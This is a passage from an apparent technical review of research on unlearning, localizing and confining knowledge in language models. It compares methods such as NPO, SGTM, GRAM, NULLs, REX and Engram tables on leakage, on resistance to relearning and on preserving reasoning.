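Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, asked whether unlearning works better when it changes the weights that hold the unwanted knowledge. They used 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, a tenth of which the model had to forget. They used NPO to train the model to make the unwanted answers less likely, but allowed only 10 per cent of the MLP value vectors to change.

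More thorough forgetting usually damages other knowledge more, so comparing two methods at a single stage can be misleading. Lee and colleagues mixed the weights of the original and unlearned models in 21 proportions. For each mixture, they measured how easily they could extract the unwanted answers and other answers. They then combined the results into a single score, with higher scores meaning a better trade-off.

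In Llama-3.1-8B, randomly chosen value vectors scored 0.529, while those chosen by three search methods scored between 0.491 and 0.525. In OLMo-2-7B, the random choice scored 0.582 and the search methods scored between 0.508 and 0.542. In two follow-up tests, one search method did slightly better than random on this score but worse on another measure.

Poor searching could explain those results, so the next experiment removed the need to search:

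1. Train the model on the answers it should keep, with all weights free to change.
2. Choose 10 per cent of the value vectors at random and train only those on the answers it should later forget.
3. Unlearn those answers by changing either the same value vectors or a different random 10 per cent.

Knowing the true location made no clear difference. Lee and colleagues tested four unlearning methods on two models with two measures, and none of the 16 differences was statistically significant. With NPO on Llama, for example, the score was 0.619 when unlearning was applied to the right region and 0.625 when it was applied to the wrong one. They also tried adjusting the weights so that every MLP layer's output matched that of the model from step 1, which had never seen the unwanted answers. Adjusting the weights in the wrong region could achieve this about as well as adjusting those in the right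 one.

They take this as strong evidence that unlearning does not depend on a particular set of weights. Their conclusion holds for the model's outputs, which are all they measured. But when they unlearned in the wrong place, the value vectors that had learned the answers did not change. Other weights must have cancelled the vectors' effect, as S did with R in the example above. The experiment shows that a model can stop giving an answer without losing the weights that produced it. It cannot show whether unlearning in the right place would make the answer harder to recover.

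### Personal data in known weights

Boglioni and colleagues built a larger test of that question. They taught the personal details of 1,200 invented people to two open models, OLMo-2 (1 billion parameters) and OLMo-3 (7 billion). They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5 per cent of the eligible weights, with no overlap between groups. The eligible weights included most of the network but not the last two blocks, which they later trained to answer questions.

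Text about a group could change only that group's weights, because the training program masked the other gradients. Ordinary text, which made up over half of the training material, could change every weight. Each group's weights were scattered individually, so no whole neuron or layer belonged to any group. Groups of 1 or 2 per cent were too small for either model to memorise enough.

Boglioni and colleagues tested email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers. For each type of data, they used 100 people whose details the model should forget (the forget set) and 100 whose details it should keep (the retain set). The model had memorised the details of all 200. The forget set came from three groups and the retain set from the other three.

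Their precision score compares the changes that unlearning makes inside and outside the forget set's weights:

precision = the probability that a random weight inside scores higher than a random weight outside.

In the simplest version, a weight's score is the size of its change. Suppose unlearning changes two weights inside the location by 5 and 2, and three weights outside it by 3, 1 and 0. The inside weight changed more in five of the six possible pairs of one inside and one outside weight, so the precision is 5/6, or about 0.83. A method that ignores the location gets about 0.5. Boglioni and colleagues also scored weights in other ways, such as by how far unlearning reversed the changes made in training, and reported the most favourable result for each method.

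They compared three existing methods with an "oracle" that was given the true location. The table shows the results for email addresses in the smaller model.

| Method | Weights it changes | Precision | Forget-set tokens still correct | Retain-set tokens still correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME | Five early-to-middle MLP layers | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| MemFlex | Modules it selects using gradients | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% |
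| SimNPO, a variant of NPO | Potentially all | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100% |
| Oracle | Only those that learned the forget set | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100% |

The oracle's high precision mainly confirms that the score works, since the oracle could not change any other weights. More interestingly, SimNPO removed most of the email addresses with a precision barely above chance. All the precision scores were similar for the other types of data and for the larger model. But SimNPO severely damaged the larger model's general knowledge, lowering its MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, while the oracle never lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

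A precision of 0.5 may be an unfairly low measure of AlphaEdit and MemFlex. Both work with larger parts of the network, and a method that selects whole layers can't pick out weights scattered at random within them. Boglioni and colleagues found that precision was no better when they looked only inside the parts each method had selected. They also tried confining the data to whole neurons and attention heads, and the models memorised it about as well, but they used scattered weights for the main tests. Whole neurons would have been a fairer target for methods that search for neurons.

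### Which data came back

To test whether unlearning had removed the data, Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models on questions about other invented people. They then prompted the models 200 times and counted how many of the 100 people in the forget set had their details leaked at least once.

For email addresses, much of the forget set resurfaced after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, less after SimNPO, and least after the oracle. But for phone and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did, so knowing the location gave no advantage. In one test with licence numbers, exactly the same people's details leaked after both methods, which suggests that some records are harder to remove. In the larger model, MemFlex leaked no phone numbers, despite a precision of 0.500.

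The oracle also used a different unlearning procedure from the other methods, a simple one that raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set. A better control would have applied the same procedure to an equally large random set of weights, as Lee and colleagues did. Without that control, it is unclear how much of the oracle's advantage came from knowing the location. The two studies are compatible if changes almost anywhere can suppress an answer but changes in the right place make some kinds of data harder to recover.

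### Is the search at fault, or the idea?

People who think facts can be located can reply that most of these failures concern particular search methods. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, report that the choice of search method strongly affects editing and unlearning. An earlier version of the paper (2024) suggests that this is because causal tracing looks for components that affect the output, including those that only extract a fact the model has already looked up. Disabling those components leaves the fact in the model's internal vectors, and an attacker may find another way to extract it. For facts about athletes, Guo and colleagues therefore targeted the MLP layers that first add the athlete's sport to those vectors. They identified these layers partly by training simple classifiers to predict the sport from the model's activity at different depths.

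*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) provides more direct support. It identifies "concept vectors", sets of weights that each encode a particular concept, for hundreds of concepts in two ordinary models. Standard unlearning methods hardly changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their effect while the model was running. Deleting the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to attempts to extract it. This suggests that some knowledge can be erased at a particular location even when nobody deliberately put it there. But the benchmark includes only concepts for which the researchers had found such a vector, so it does not show how common these vectors are.

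Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Routing for Unlearning*, look for where a model expresses a concept rather than where it retrieves it. They select the units in the last few blocks whose activity varies most across the forget set, then train small added modules to turn those units down when the input concerns the forget set. In one benchmark, adversarial questions recovered much less of the unwanted knowledge than they did with the best rival method (a score of 0.052 against 0.250). The original weights are unchanged, so anyone who removed the modules would get the knowledge back, although Prenkaj and colleagues say it is gone. Their result is better evidence that location can show where to block an answer than that it can show where to erase a fact.

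Niu and colleagues also think understanding models better could still improve editing. They blame the focus on MLP layers and recommend studying everything that contributes to an answer, including attention.

Better search methods would not explain why Lee and colleagues gained nothing from knowing the true location. But their result shares a limitation with Boglioni and colleagues' tests. Both groups confined the unwanted data to chosen weights, which shows that a network can store data in a scattered set of weights, but not that ordinary training would put it there. When Boglioni and colleagues trained the models without masks, the models memorised more of the personal data, and nothing restricted it to any particular 5 per cent of the weights. An ordinary model may therefore have no location like the one given to the oracle.

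Boglioni and colleagues accept that ordinary models may not store memories in very specific places. For sensitive data, they suggest that confining what the model memorises to chosen parameters during training may be better than searching for it afterwards.

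## How much knowledge escapes the region, and can removed knowledge be recovered?

Confining knowledge during training means a developer doesn't have to search for it afterwards, but it is only useful if little of the knowledge ends up outside the designated parameters. Researchers usually compare confinement with data filtering, because a model trained without texts about viruses, for example, never learns about them. When every text is labelled correctly, the best confinement methods come close to filtering, and when many labels are missing they do better. Moving knowledge out of a model after training works much less well.

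### Measuring leakage

Shilov and colleagues measured leakage in their bilingual model by working out how much Spanish an ordinary model would have to read to predict Spanish equally well. They trained a series of ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish, which gave them a curve relating Spanish tokens to the loss on Spanish text. They then trained a model with SGTM, leaving a fifth of the Spanish (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After deleting the designated weights, they looked up the remaining model's loss on the curve. It matched an ordinary model that had read 965,000 Spanish tokens, so

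leakage = 965,000 ÷ 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7 per cent.

A filter that missed the same 144 million tokens would have a leakage of 100 per cent by definition, because an ordinary model learns from all its training text. By this measure, SGTM reduced the effect of the missed text by a factor of about 150. Leakage stayed between 0.5 and 2 per cent even with up to 40 per cent of the Spanish text unlabelled.

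This is better evidence of absorption than the gradients described earlier, because it measures how well the shared weights can predict Spanish.

Larger models leaked less at every proportion of missing labels, across four sizes between 8 and 64 million parameters. The region had 64 neurons and one attention head per block in every model, so its share of the MLP neurons fell from 12.5 to 3.1 per cent as the models grew. The larger models were also trained on more text, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of size from that of longer training.

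The true leakage could be somewhat higher than these figures, because after a deletion a model may assign extremely low probabilities to Spanish words even if it still knows some Spanish. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other tests by training one small adjustment for each token in the vocabulary, but they did not apply the correction when they measured leakage.

NULLs give each source its own selection of sink neurons, and leakage depends on how many sinks the sources share. Ghosal and colleagues varied the size of the pool of sinks in models trained on a quarter of Wikipedia. With a smaller pool, switching off an article's sinks left the model with slightly more knowledge of the article than a model never trained on it. This fits their theory that knowledge collects in the sinks because other texts interfere with them less.

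### Turning loss into training time

Losses are hard to compare across subjects and model sizes, because late improvements take much more training than early ones. Roland and colleagues therefore convert losses into amounts of training. While an ordinary model trains on all the data, they record its loss on each subject about 100 times and fit the curve

L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α),

where s is the number of training steps and A, s₀ and α are constants. Reading the curve backwards gives the step at which the ordinary model reached any given loss. The compute ratio is then

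steps to reach the tested model's loss ÷ steps to reach the ordinary model's final loss.

A ratio of 0.5 on virology means that the tested model predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did halfway through its training. Small differences in loss can change the ratio a lot. For example, if α is 0.1 and s₀ is zero, a loss of 3.30 instead of 3.16 gives a ratio of (3.16 ÷ 3.30)¹⁰, or about 0.65.

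Even perfect removal does not reduce the ratio to zero, because much of the loss on any subject comes from ordinary grammar and vocabulary. In a test on children's stories, filtered models scored 0.78 on topics left out of their training data.

Roland and colleagues used the same stories, with four topics restricted, to show how leakage depends on GRAM's auxiliary spread, which is the chance that text on a restricted topic changes the shared weights as well as that topic's module. The table gives compute ratios for the two extreme settings.

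| Auxiliary spread | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after fine-tuning on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

When the shared weights learned from every restricted story, the model did better on everything the developer wanted to keep, but a little fine-tuning restored almost all the deleted knowledge. The researchers chose values of 0.3 and 0.5 for their main experiments.

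### When labels are missing

Cloud and colleagues tested whether gradient routing handles missing labels better than filtering does. They used a 28-million-parameter model and a forget set of children's stories that mentioned trees, forests or woodlands. Whenever some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more knowledge of the forget set than filtering did. But it also made the model worse at the other stories, and the more text they routed, the worse it became. DEMix removed nothing unless every story was labeled.

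SGTM reduced this damage but did not eliminate it. When 1 per cent of the Spanish had no label, SGTM removed almost as much knowledge of Spanish as a perfect filter. But its final performance on English only about matched what a model trained with a filter that caught 99 per cent of the Spanish had reached after four-fifths of its training. When Shilov and colleagues simulated classifiers with many error rates, filtering matched SGTM's removal only if the classifier found every Spanish story.

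Roland and colleagues ran a harder test, in which they hid half of the labels, on a 400-million-parameter model with the four restricted subjects described earlier. On the subjects they were supposed to remove, filtering and LoRA both had a compute ratio of 0.85, while GRAM had 0.60. On general text, GRAM scored 0.96 and filtering 0.99.

That is a large advantage with a small drawback, but GRAM needed adjusting to achieve it. The original design didn't work well with so many missing labels, so the researchers made each module about an eighth of its usual size and slightly shrank the main MLP.

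### Training removed knowledge back in

Further training helps to show whether a deletion removed knowledge or only hid it, because hidden knowledge should come back quickly.

Shilov and colleagues tried this after removing biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They fine-tuned all the weights on an equal mix of biology and other articles until the model predicted biology as well as an ordinary model. They compared SGTM with RMU, the unlearning method described earlier, and with two filters. The weak filter left out articles classified as biology. The strict one also left out medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

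| Method | Steps to recover | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The original training text contained about 137 million tokens of biology. Undoing SGTM therefore took about two-thirds as much biology text as the ordinary model was trained on, while undoing RMU took about a tenth. No method of removal can resist relearning much better than filtering does, because anyone with enough biology text can teach a model biology.

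The SGTM model may have resisted relearning partly because it was slightly worse at everything. To check this, the researchers compared it with earlier checkpoints of the filtered models that matched its general performance. In this comparison, SGTM recovered in about as many steps as the weakly filtered model. Its loss on biology also fell faster at first, so the deletion had probably hidden some of the model's knowledge rather than removed it.

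GRAM gave similar results on the children's stories. Roland and colleagues compared it with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to assign every token equal probability on unwanted text. They then fine-tuned each model for 75 steps on 128 passages from each removed topic. All the figures below are compute ratios.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after fine-tuning |
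|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Fine-tuning almost completely reversed MaxEnt's removal of knowledge, but GRAM resisted it as well as filtering did. LoRA scored lower on the removed topics partly because its model was weaker, since that model also did worst on general stories. The pattern was the same in an 800-million-parameter model trained on web text and the four restricted subjects, except that LoRA matched GRAM. In that test, the attacker had about half a million tokens on each subject, or 1.3 per cent of what the original training data contained. Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with much more text to recover part of the knowledge even from a filtered model.

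These results are considerably better than those of the original gradient routing. In the experiment with stories about trees, Cloud and colleagues found that the original method resisted retraining no better than RMU once they accounted for the general damage it had caused. In their 700-million-parameter model, deleting the virology neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. They repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web text, then retrained it on two biology documents. The loss was still 0.18 above its original value on hazardous biology and 0.03 above on web text, so the effect on biology was real but small.

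The most severe attacks were on a NULL trained on the seven Harry Potter books along with 3.8 billion tokens of mostly web text. With the books' sinks switched off, its loss on the books matched that of a model trained without them. Given the first words of the first book, it wrote about a city council instead of Hogwarts. Ghosal and colleagues then searched automatically for token strings that would make the model reproduce passages, but this worked no better than on the model trained without the books. When they fine-tuned both models on part of the text, the two learned the rest at about the same rate. An ordinary model that had unlearned the books with NPO recovered them within ten steps.

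All this assumes that the attacker cannot switch the books' sinks back on, so a company that publishes the weights would have to delete those neurons first.

### Moving knowledge out of a trained model

With further training, Qwen3.5 regained much less knowledge of hazardous biology after REX than after RMU, the most effective of nine rival methods on that test. That result reflects both the deletion of the new experts and the cleanup that follows, so it doesn't show how well deletion alone resists further training. Jin and colleagues also tested the two steps separately. The table gives percentage scores on the test of hazardous biology, where guessing would score 25.

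| Version of the model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| New experts deleted, no cleanup | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| Cleanup only | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
| Deletion and cleanup | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| Cleanup only, then further training | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |
| Deletion and cleanup, then further training | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| The same, with the new experts present during the further training | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |

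Deleting the new experts left most of the knowledge in the models. Qwen3.5 kept about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing, and Gemma 4 kept more than four-fifths. The large shift in routing described earlier was therefore a poor indicator of where the knowledge was stored.

The effect was specific to the deleted experts, since Intern-S2's score hardly changed when Jin and colleagues deleted the same number of original experts at random. But masking gradients can only keep new knowledge out of the original experts. It can't remove what they already held, and catastrophic forgetting removed only part of that.

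Further training then undid much of the cleanup. In two of the three models, the score returned almost exactly to its level after the deletion alone (63.0 against 62.9, and 64.6 against 64.3), as we would expect if the cleanup had only hidden the remaining knowledge. The effect of the deletion lasted better, since models with the deletion ended about 16 points below those with only the cleanup.

The headline figure of 42.8 per cent depends on having the new experts back in place during the further training. The original developer can arrange this, but someone who has downloaded the public version does not have those experts. The 63.0 per cent figure is therefore more relevant to a model with public weights. Even that may be too optimistic, because the further training used general instructions with the life sciences left out, whereas an attacker would train on biology.

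REX worked better for cybersecurity. Qwen3.5's score on a test of hazardous knowledge in that field fell from 57.6 to 28.2 per cent, and further training without the new experts raised it only to 35.9 per cent.

### What disappears along with the target

Biology overlaps with medicine and chemistry, so removing knowledge of one can damage knowledge of the others. Shilov and colleagues measured this damage in their Wikipedia models as a compute penalty, which is how much less compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss.

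| Test articles | SGTM | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General knowledge | 5% | −10% | −15% |

SGTM removed the most biology knowledge and preserved more of the related subjects than the strict filter. The weak filter removed nearly as much biology and preserved far more of the related subjects, but Shilov and colleagues warn against concluding that it is the better choice, because a large, capable model could learn a great deal from the few biology passages that a weak filter misses.

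REX also removed harmless knowledge. On ten exam subjects in biology and health, Intern-S2 scored 68.2 per cent after the full procedure, compared with 85.8 per cent after the cleanup alone. On all other subjects, the two versions scored within a point of each other. The safer model might therefore be much less useful to a hospital.

NULLs can remove much smaller pieces of knowledge. Ghosal and colleagues tested the Wikipedia model described earlier, which has a billion parameters, with fill-in-the-blank questions. They scored each answer with the truth ratio,

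probability of the right answer ÷ average probability of plausible wrong answers,

adjusted for the length of the answers. They counted a fact as known if the ratio was above 1. For comparison, they also trained a model without the target articles, and used it to sort the facts in those articles into three groups.

| Group | Where the fact appears | Model trained without the article | NULL with the article's sinks off |
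|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | Only in the article | Does not know it | Does not know it |
| Inferred | Only in the article | Can work it out from other text | Still knows it |
| Shared | In several articles | Knows it | Still knows it |

The NULL's average truth ratios were close to those of the retrained model in all three groups. Two standard unlearning methods, NPO and gradient ascent, did much worse. They damaged facts in similar articles at about the same rate as they removed facts that appeared only in the target article.

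Retraining may be the wrong standard for some removal requests, because a model retrained without a document can still infer some of the facts in it. A newspaper that withdraws an article has little reason to object if the model can guess part of it from other sources, but a person who asks a company to remove their home address would object if the model could still work it out.

### Larger models and the price of separation

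Roland and colleagues trained GRAM models with between 50 million and 5 billion parameters, increasing the amount of training text in proportion. They kept the virology module, removed the other three, and compared the resulting models with models trained on filtered data. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at every size. As the models grew, their compute ratios on the removed subjects fell, both before and after fine-tuning.

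This is probably because small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text. A larger model learns more that is specific to nuclear physics, which it cannot learn from general text. The trend after fine-tuning is less impressive than it looks, because the attacker always had the same half a million tokens on each subject. That was about a fifth of the smallest model's training data on a subject, but only about 0.2 per cent of the largest model's.

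Even as the ratio falls, larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, as Roland and colleagues note in their summary of the work. The ratio compares a model with an ordinary one of the same size, and half the training (a ratio of 0.5) can teach a 5-billion-parameter model more than a 50-million-parameter model ever learns. Filtering has the same problem. The ratio cannot show whether a model is safe to release, because that depends on what the model can do.

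The researchers trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes. The largest model did better on virology than the trend predicted, apparently because they had changed how they combined gradients but still showed it virology text three times as often as usual. A check at 200 million parameters suggests that this change hardly affects the removed subjects.

The penalties for using these methods are small. The researchers' two estimates of SGTM's penalty on general knowledge were about 5 and 6 per cent. One GRAM model took the same compute to train as an ordinary model and could replace five filtered models, which together would take five times as much. NULLs averaged 56.0 per cent on four standard benchmarks, compared with 55.5 per cent for an ordinary model of the same size.

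SGTM has a drawback for a developer who wants to offer the confined knowledge to some users. The Wikipedia model was poor at biology even before the deletion, with a compute penalty of 85 per cent, because so few weights could learn from biology articles. Shilov and colleagues reduced this penalty to 30 per cent by enlarging the region and letting biology articles change some of the shared weights, but the removal was then less thorough, with the penalty after deletion falling from 99 to 88 per cent.

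### Objections to the evidence

Most of these models are tiny by current standards. The trends with size are encouraging, but the leakage measurements stop at 64 million parameters and the GRAM experiments at 5 billion. REX was the only method tested on models with tens of billions of parameters, and it also left the most knowledge behind. That is probably due more to timing than to model size, because REX starts after the model has learned the knowledge and then has to move it.

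The topics are also mostly stand-ins for dangerous ones. Spanish is unusually easy to separate from English, and biology made up nearly 4 per cent of the Wikipedia text, probably far more than the share of weapons-related material on the web. Shilov and colleagues got similar results when they removed articles on the military and warfare instead. GRAM's virology papers are closer to dangerous knowledge, but general virology is still much broader than what someone would need to know to build a weapon.

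A model that predicts text badly may still be able to help with a dangerous task. Shilov and colleagues looked at the loss on individual tokens and found moderately higher losses across biology text in general, which ruled out the possibility that a few very unlikely words accounted for most of the rise. But their models were too small to give meaningful results on tests of dangerous knowledge. The evidence for REX and NULLs is better on this point because it includes tests of answers to questions as well as loss.

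Labelling errors may be a more serious problem. Roland and colleagues hid half of the labels at random, so the labelled half resembled the rest. A real classifier is more likely to miss a particular kind of text, such as a dangerous method described in harmless-sounding language. If the region never learns to respond to that kind of text, it may not absorb the knowledge the text contains. Roland and colleagues list this as an open question.

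There is some evidence that absorption extends beyond the labeled material. The biology experiment used labels from Wikipedia's own classifier, which doesn't label medical articles as biology even though they contain plenty of it. SGTM still removed more biology than either filter. Cloud and colleagues routed only 20 words connected with virology, yet the lasting rise in loss on hazardous biology was almost the same when they left those words out of the test (0.17 instead of 0.18). Neither experiment included attempts to get text past the classifier.

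It is also unclear whether the separation survives the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Roland and colleagues say such training could strengthen or weaken it, and Ghosal and colleagues leave the question open for NULLs.

Finally, an attacker may not need to restore the missing knowledge to the weights. Anyone who has a paper on growing a pathogen can paste it into the prompt and ask the model to explain it. Filtered models are vulnerable to this, and Shilov and colleagues expect models trained with SGTM to be vulnerable too. They say confinement should be one safeguard among several. It would still make the model less useful to someone who doesn't know which paper to look for, but it cannot stop a model that reasons well from using facts supplied in the prompt.

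## Can facts be separated from the ability to reason with them?

People who want to keep facts in a separate memory hope the rest of the network can specialise in reasoning. But if reasoning relies on facts stored in the same weights, a separate memory can hold only part of what a model knows. Experiments so far suggest that a developer can move rare facts about particular names out of the shared weights with little harm to reasoning. Arithmetic, common knowledge and expertise are much harder to sort into facts and skills.

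### Switching the table off

Cheng and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model with Engram, then set the table's output to zero and left the rest of the network unchanged. On tests of factual recall, the model kept 29 to 44 per cent of its original score, with the lowest figure on the general-knowledge questions of TriviaQA. On reading comprehension tests, where the passage contains the answer, it kept 81 to 93 per cent.

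We would expect this result if the table stored the facts and the other weights handled reading. But the network had never trained without its table, and Cheng and colleagues focused on recall and reading because they thought this mismatch between training and testing could make results on mixed tasks unreliable. The test therefore shows that the model can still read without its table, but gives little evidence about whether it can still work through a maths problem.

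The table may also hold names more than facts. The gate opened most at the end of names such as "Alexander the Great" and "the Milky Way", and of stock phrases such as "By the way". If the table does mainly hold names, switching it off could stop a model from recognising Alexander's name, and the model might then fail to answer who taught him even if the shared weights still store the answer. Reading comprehension would suffer less because a model can often find an answer in a passage without stored information about the people in it.

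*User as Engram* (Li, 2026) found the same contrast between recall and reading in much smaller models, though the effect was only about a tenth as large. Two other models, Logos and Praxis, described in *Think Twice* (2026), were trained with Engram-style tables, but their gates ended up almost shut, at 0.014 or less. Removing the tables made so little difference that the developers released both models without them, which cut 1.8 billion parameters from Logos. They point out that the first two layers already combined neighbouring tokens before the first lookup. If that is why the tables were barely used, their main function was to recognise phrases, which the early layers had already done.

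### Why reasoning scores rose

The model with a table outperformed the equally large mixture of experts mentioned earlier on reasoning as well as knowledge. Both models trained on the same text, but the one with the table had 55 experts per layer for the router to choose from instead of 72.

| Test | Without a table | With a table |
|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning puzzles) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 |
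| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA (mostly little-known subjects) | 19.2 | 19.4 |

Surprisingly, a table for storing facts improved performance most on reasoning puzzles and least on recall of obscure facts. Cheng and colleagues explain that, with the table, the early layers no longer have to piece together familiar names, which leaves more layers for reasoning.

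They checked this by comparing the two models layer by layer using CKA, a measure that is high when inputs with similar representations in one layer also have similar representations in the other. Layer 5 of the model with a table was most similar to about layer 12 of the model without one. Predictions read from the early layers were also closer to the final prediction when the model had a table.

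The layer comparison used the model's vectors at the last token of people's and places' names, where a table of phrases should help most. The comparison is good evidence that the model recognises names in earlier layers, but it doesn't show what the model does with the layers this frees up. Tests on texts of up to 32,000 tokens are some evidence that it uses them well. When the two models had the same prediction error before training on long texts, the one with a table scored 87.2 on following a chain of variables through a text, compared with 77.0 for the other.

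None of this shows that facts have left the shared weights. A table that supplied only the meanings of phrases would free the same early layers, and every fact about Alexander could stay in the shared weights. The small gain on PopQA fits this explanation, but it is also consistent with the table having taken over facts that the experts would otherwise have stored. To decide between these explanations, a researcher would have to measure how many facts the shared weights still store, for example by training them briefly to work without the table. The gain in reasoning may not be general, since the Qwen team found no clear improvement when it repeated the comparison.

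### Splitting weights by curvature

Another way to look for a division is to remove from an ordinary model the weights it uses for memorised text. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, without choosing any facts in advance. They used curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move from their trained values in a given direction.

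A direction that the model uses only to recite one passage has a high curvature for that passage and almost none for other texts. If its curvature is 100 for one text in a thousand and zero for the rest, its average is 0.1. A direction that the model uses for every text, with a curvature of 1 each time, has an average of 1. Removing the directions with the lowest average curvature should therefore erase memorised passages first and spare general abilities.

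For each matrix W they edited, the method works as follows:

1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens of text and record the matrix's inputs and the gradients at its output.
2. Find the main directions vⱼ among the inputs and uᵢ among the gradients, along with their strengths μⱼ and λᵢ.
3. Rewrite the matrix as W = Σ Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.
4. Rank the terms of this sum by λᵢμⱼ, which estimates their average curvature. Keep the highest until they make up 60 per cent of the total, and set the rest to zero.

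With gradient strengths of 4 and 1 and input strengths of 3 and 1, for example, the four products are 12, 4, 3 and 1. The first already makes up 60 per cent of the total, so the method drops the other three terms. Each term has the same form as a fact in the matrix memory, vkᵀ, so the method removes patterns spread across the whole matrix rather than individual weights.

Merullo and colleagues edited MLP matrices in three late layers of OLMo-2 7B and measured how much of its original performance the model kept.

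| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source to read | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Maths, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

Word-for-word memory and logical reasoning depend on different patterns in these layers, and factual recall falls between the two. After the removal, the model still answered most of the factual questions it had answered before, so the removed part cannot be its main store of facts.

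Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78 per cent of its original value for naming companies' chief executives, but hardly changed for naming countries' largest cities. A fact that appears in many different texts may come to depend on patterns that many inputs share, and this method keeps those patterns.

Arithmetic behaved more like memory than like reasoning. When asked for the total number of sheep in three cities, the edited model correctly worked out that they had 20, 80 and 160, using the same words as the original model, but added these up to 220 instead of 260. On a harder version of MMLU, its maths score fell from 23.4 to 15.8 per cent, while its computer science score stayed at about 26. Merullo and colleagues think the model may have memorised sums, or that exact calculation may need narrow directions that few other tasks use. Either way, deleting "memory" by this method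 would also damage arithmetic.

The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8. Merullo and colleagues chose the layers by testing which edits best suppressed recitation, so editing other layers might separate facts from reasoning better or worse.

### One user's facts, stored in three ways

Li added new facts about invented users to a model and tested whether it could reason with those facts. A direct question might be "What is the name of this user's cardiologist?", while an indirect one might be "Where should this user go for a heart check-up?"

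The main tests used a 1.2-billion-parameter model and 20 users. When Li trained a separate adapter on each user's facts, the model answered 99 per cent of direct questions but only 6 per cent of indirect ones. For 17 of the 20 users, it did worse on indirect questions than it had before learning anything about them. An adapter changes matrices that the model uses for every input, and these adapters more than tripled the loss on unrelated text.

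Li then wrote each user's facts into rows of an Engram table, which left the loss on unrelated text almost unchanged. With the table alone, the model answered 23 per cent of the indirect questions. Li also trained one adapter for all users. The training used ten other users, with their relevant facts in the prompt, so that the adapter would learn to use such facts without learning these users' details. With both the table and the shared adapter, the model answered 100 per cent of direct questions and 44 per cent of indirect ones.

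This supports storing facts and skills separately, but the damage from the adapters depended heavily on the model. When Li repeated the adapter test on four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, indirect accuracy rose by 9 to 22 points, and at most a fifth of users were worse off. Stronger models can apparently learn new facts through their shared matrices and still reason.

Li compared the table with retrieval, giving the retrieved facts to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model about two and a half times as large. Retrieval scored a few points higher than the table when the search covered only the user's own 34 facts, but it scored lower when the search covered 100 or more. The three best matches included everything the question required 62 per cent of the time with 34 facts and 9 per cent of the time with 1,000.

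That comparison favours the table, because Li added the extra facts, which came from other users, only to the retrieval store, while the table still held 34 facts. In a separate test with 1,000 facts in one user's table, the model's first choice was right only 35 per cent of the time.

The model did best with retrieval and the shared adapter combined, answering 54 per cent of indirect questions with 34 facts and 47 per cent with 1,000. The same adapter therefore helped the model use facts whether they came from a table or a prompt. This is better evidence for a separable skill than the table's result alone, although the skill was fairly simple.

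### Facts that a model needs halfway through

Many questions require a model to find one fact before it can look for the next. Li stored 63 pairs of facts, such as "my doctor is Patel" and "Patel works at Globex", then asked questions such as where the user's doctor works. The model recalled the individual facts 99.2 per cent of the time. It answered 90.6 per cent of the questions that happened to end with the words Li had used to store the second fact, but only 12.9 per cent of the others.

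The network looks up rows in the table using words from the text, and "Where does my doctor work?" does not contain "Patel". The network might infer internally that the doctor is Patel, but it cannot look up a row using a name that isn't in the text.

Storing facts in ordinary weights raises a related problem, because a token's vector passes through each layer only once. If the model identifies Patel in layer 20 but Patel's employer is stored only in layer 10, the vector has already passed the layer it needs. To chain facts without writing out the intermediate steps, a model must therefore be able to read them at several depths. Engram's two lookups don't solve this because both use the same written words.

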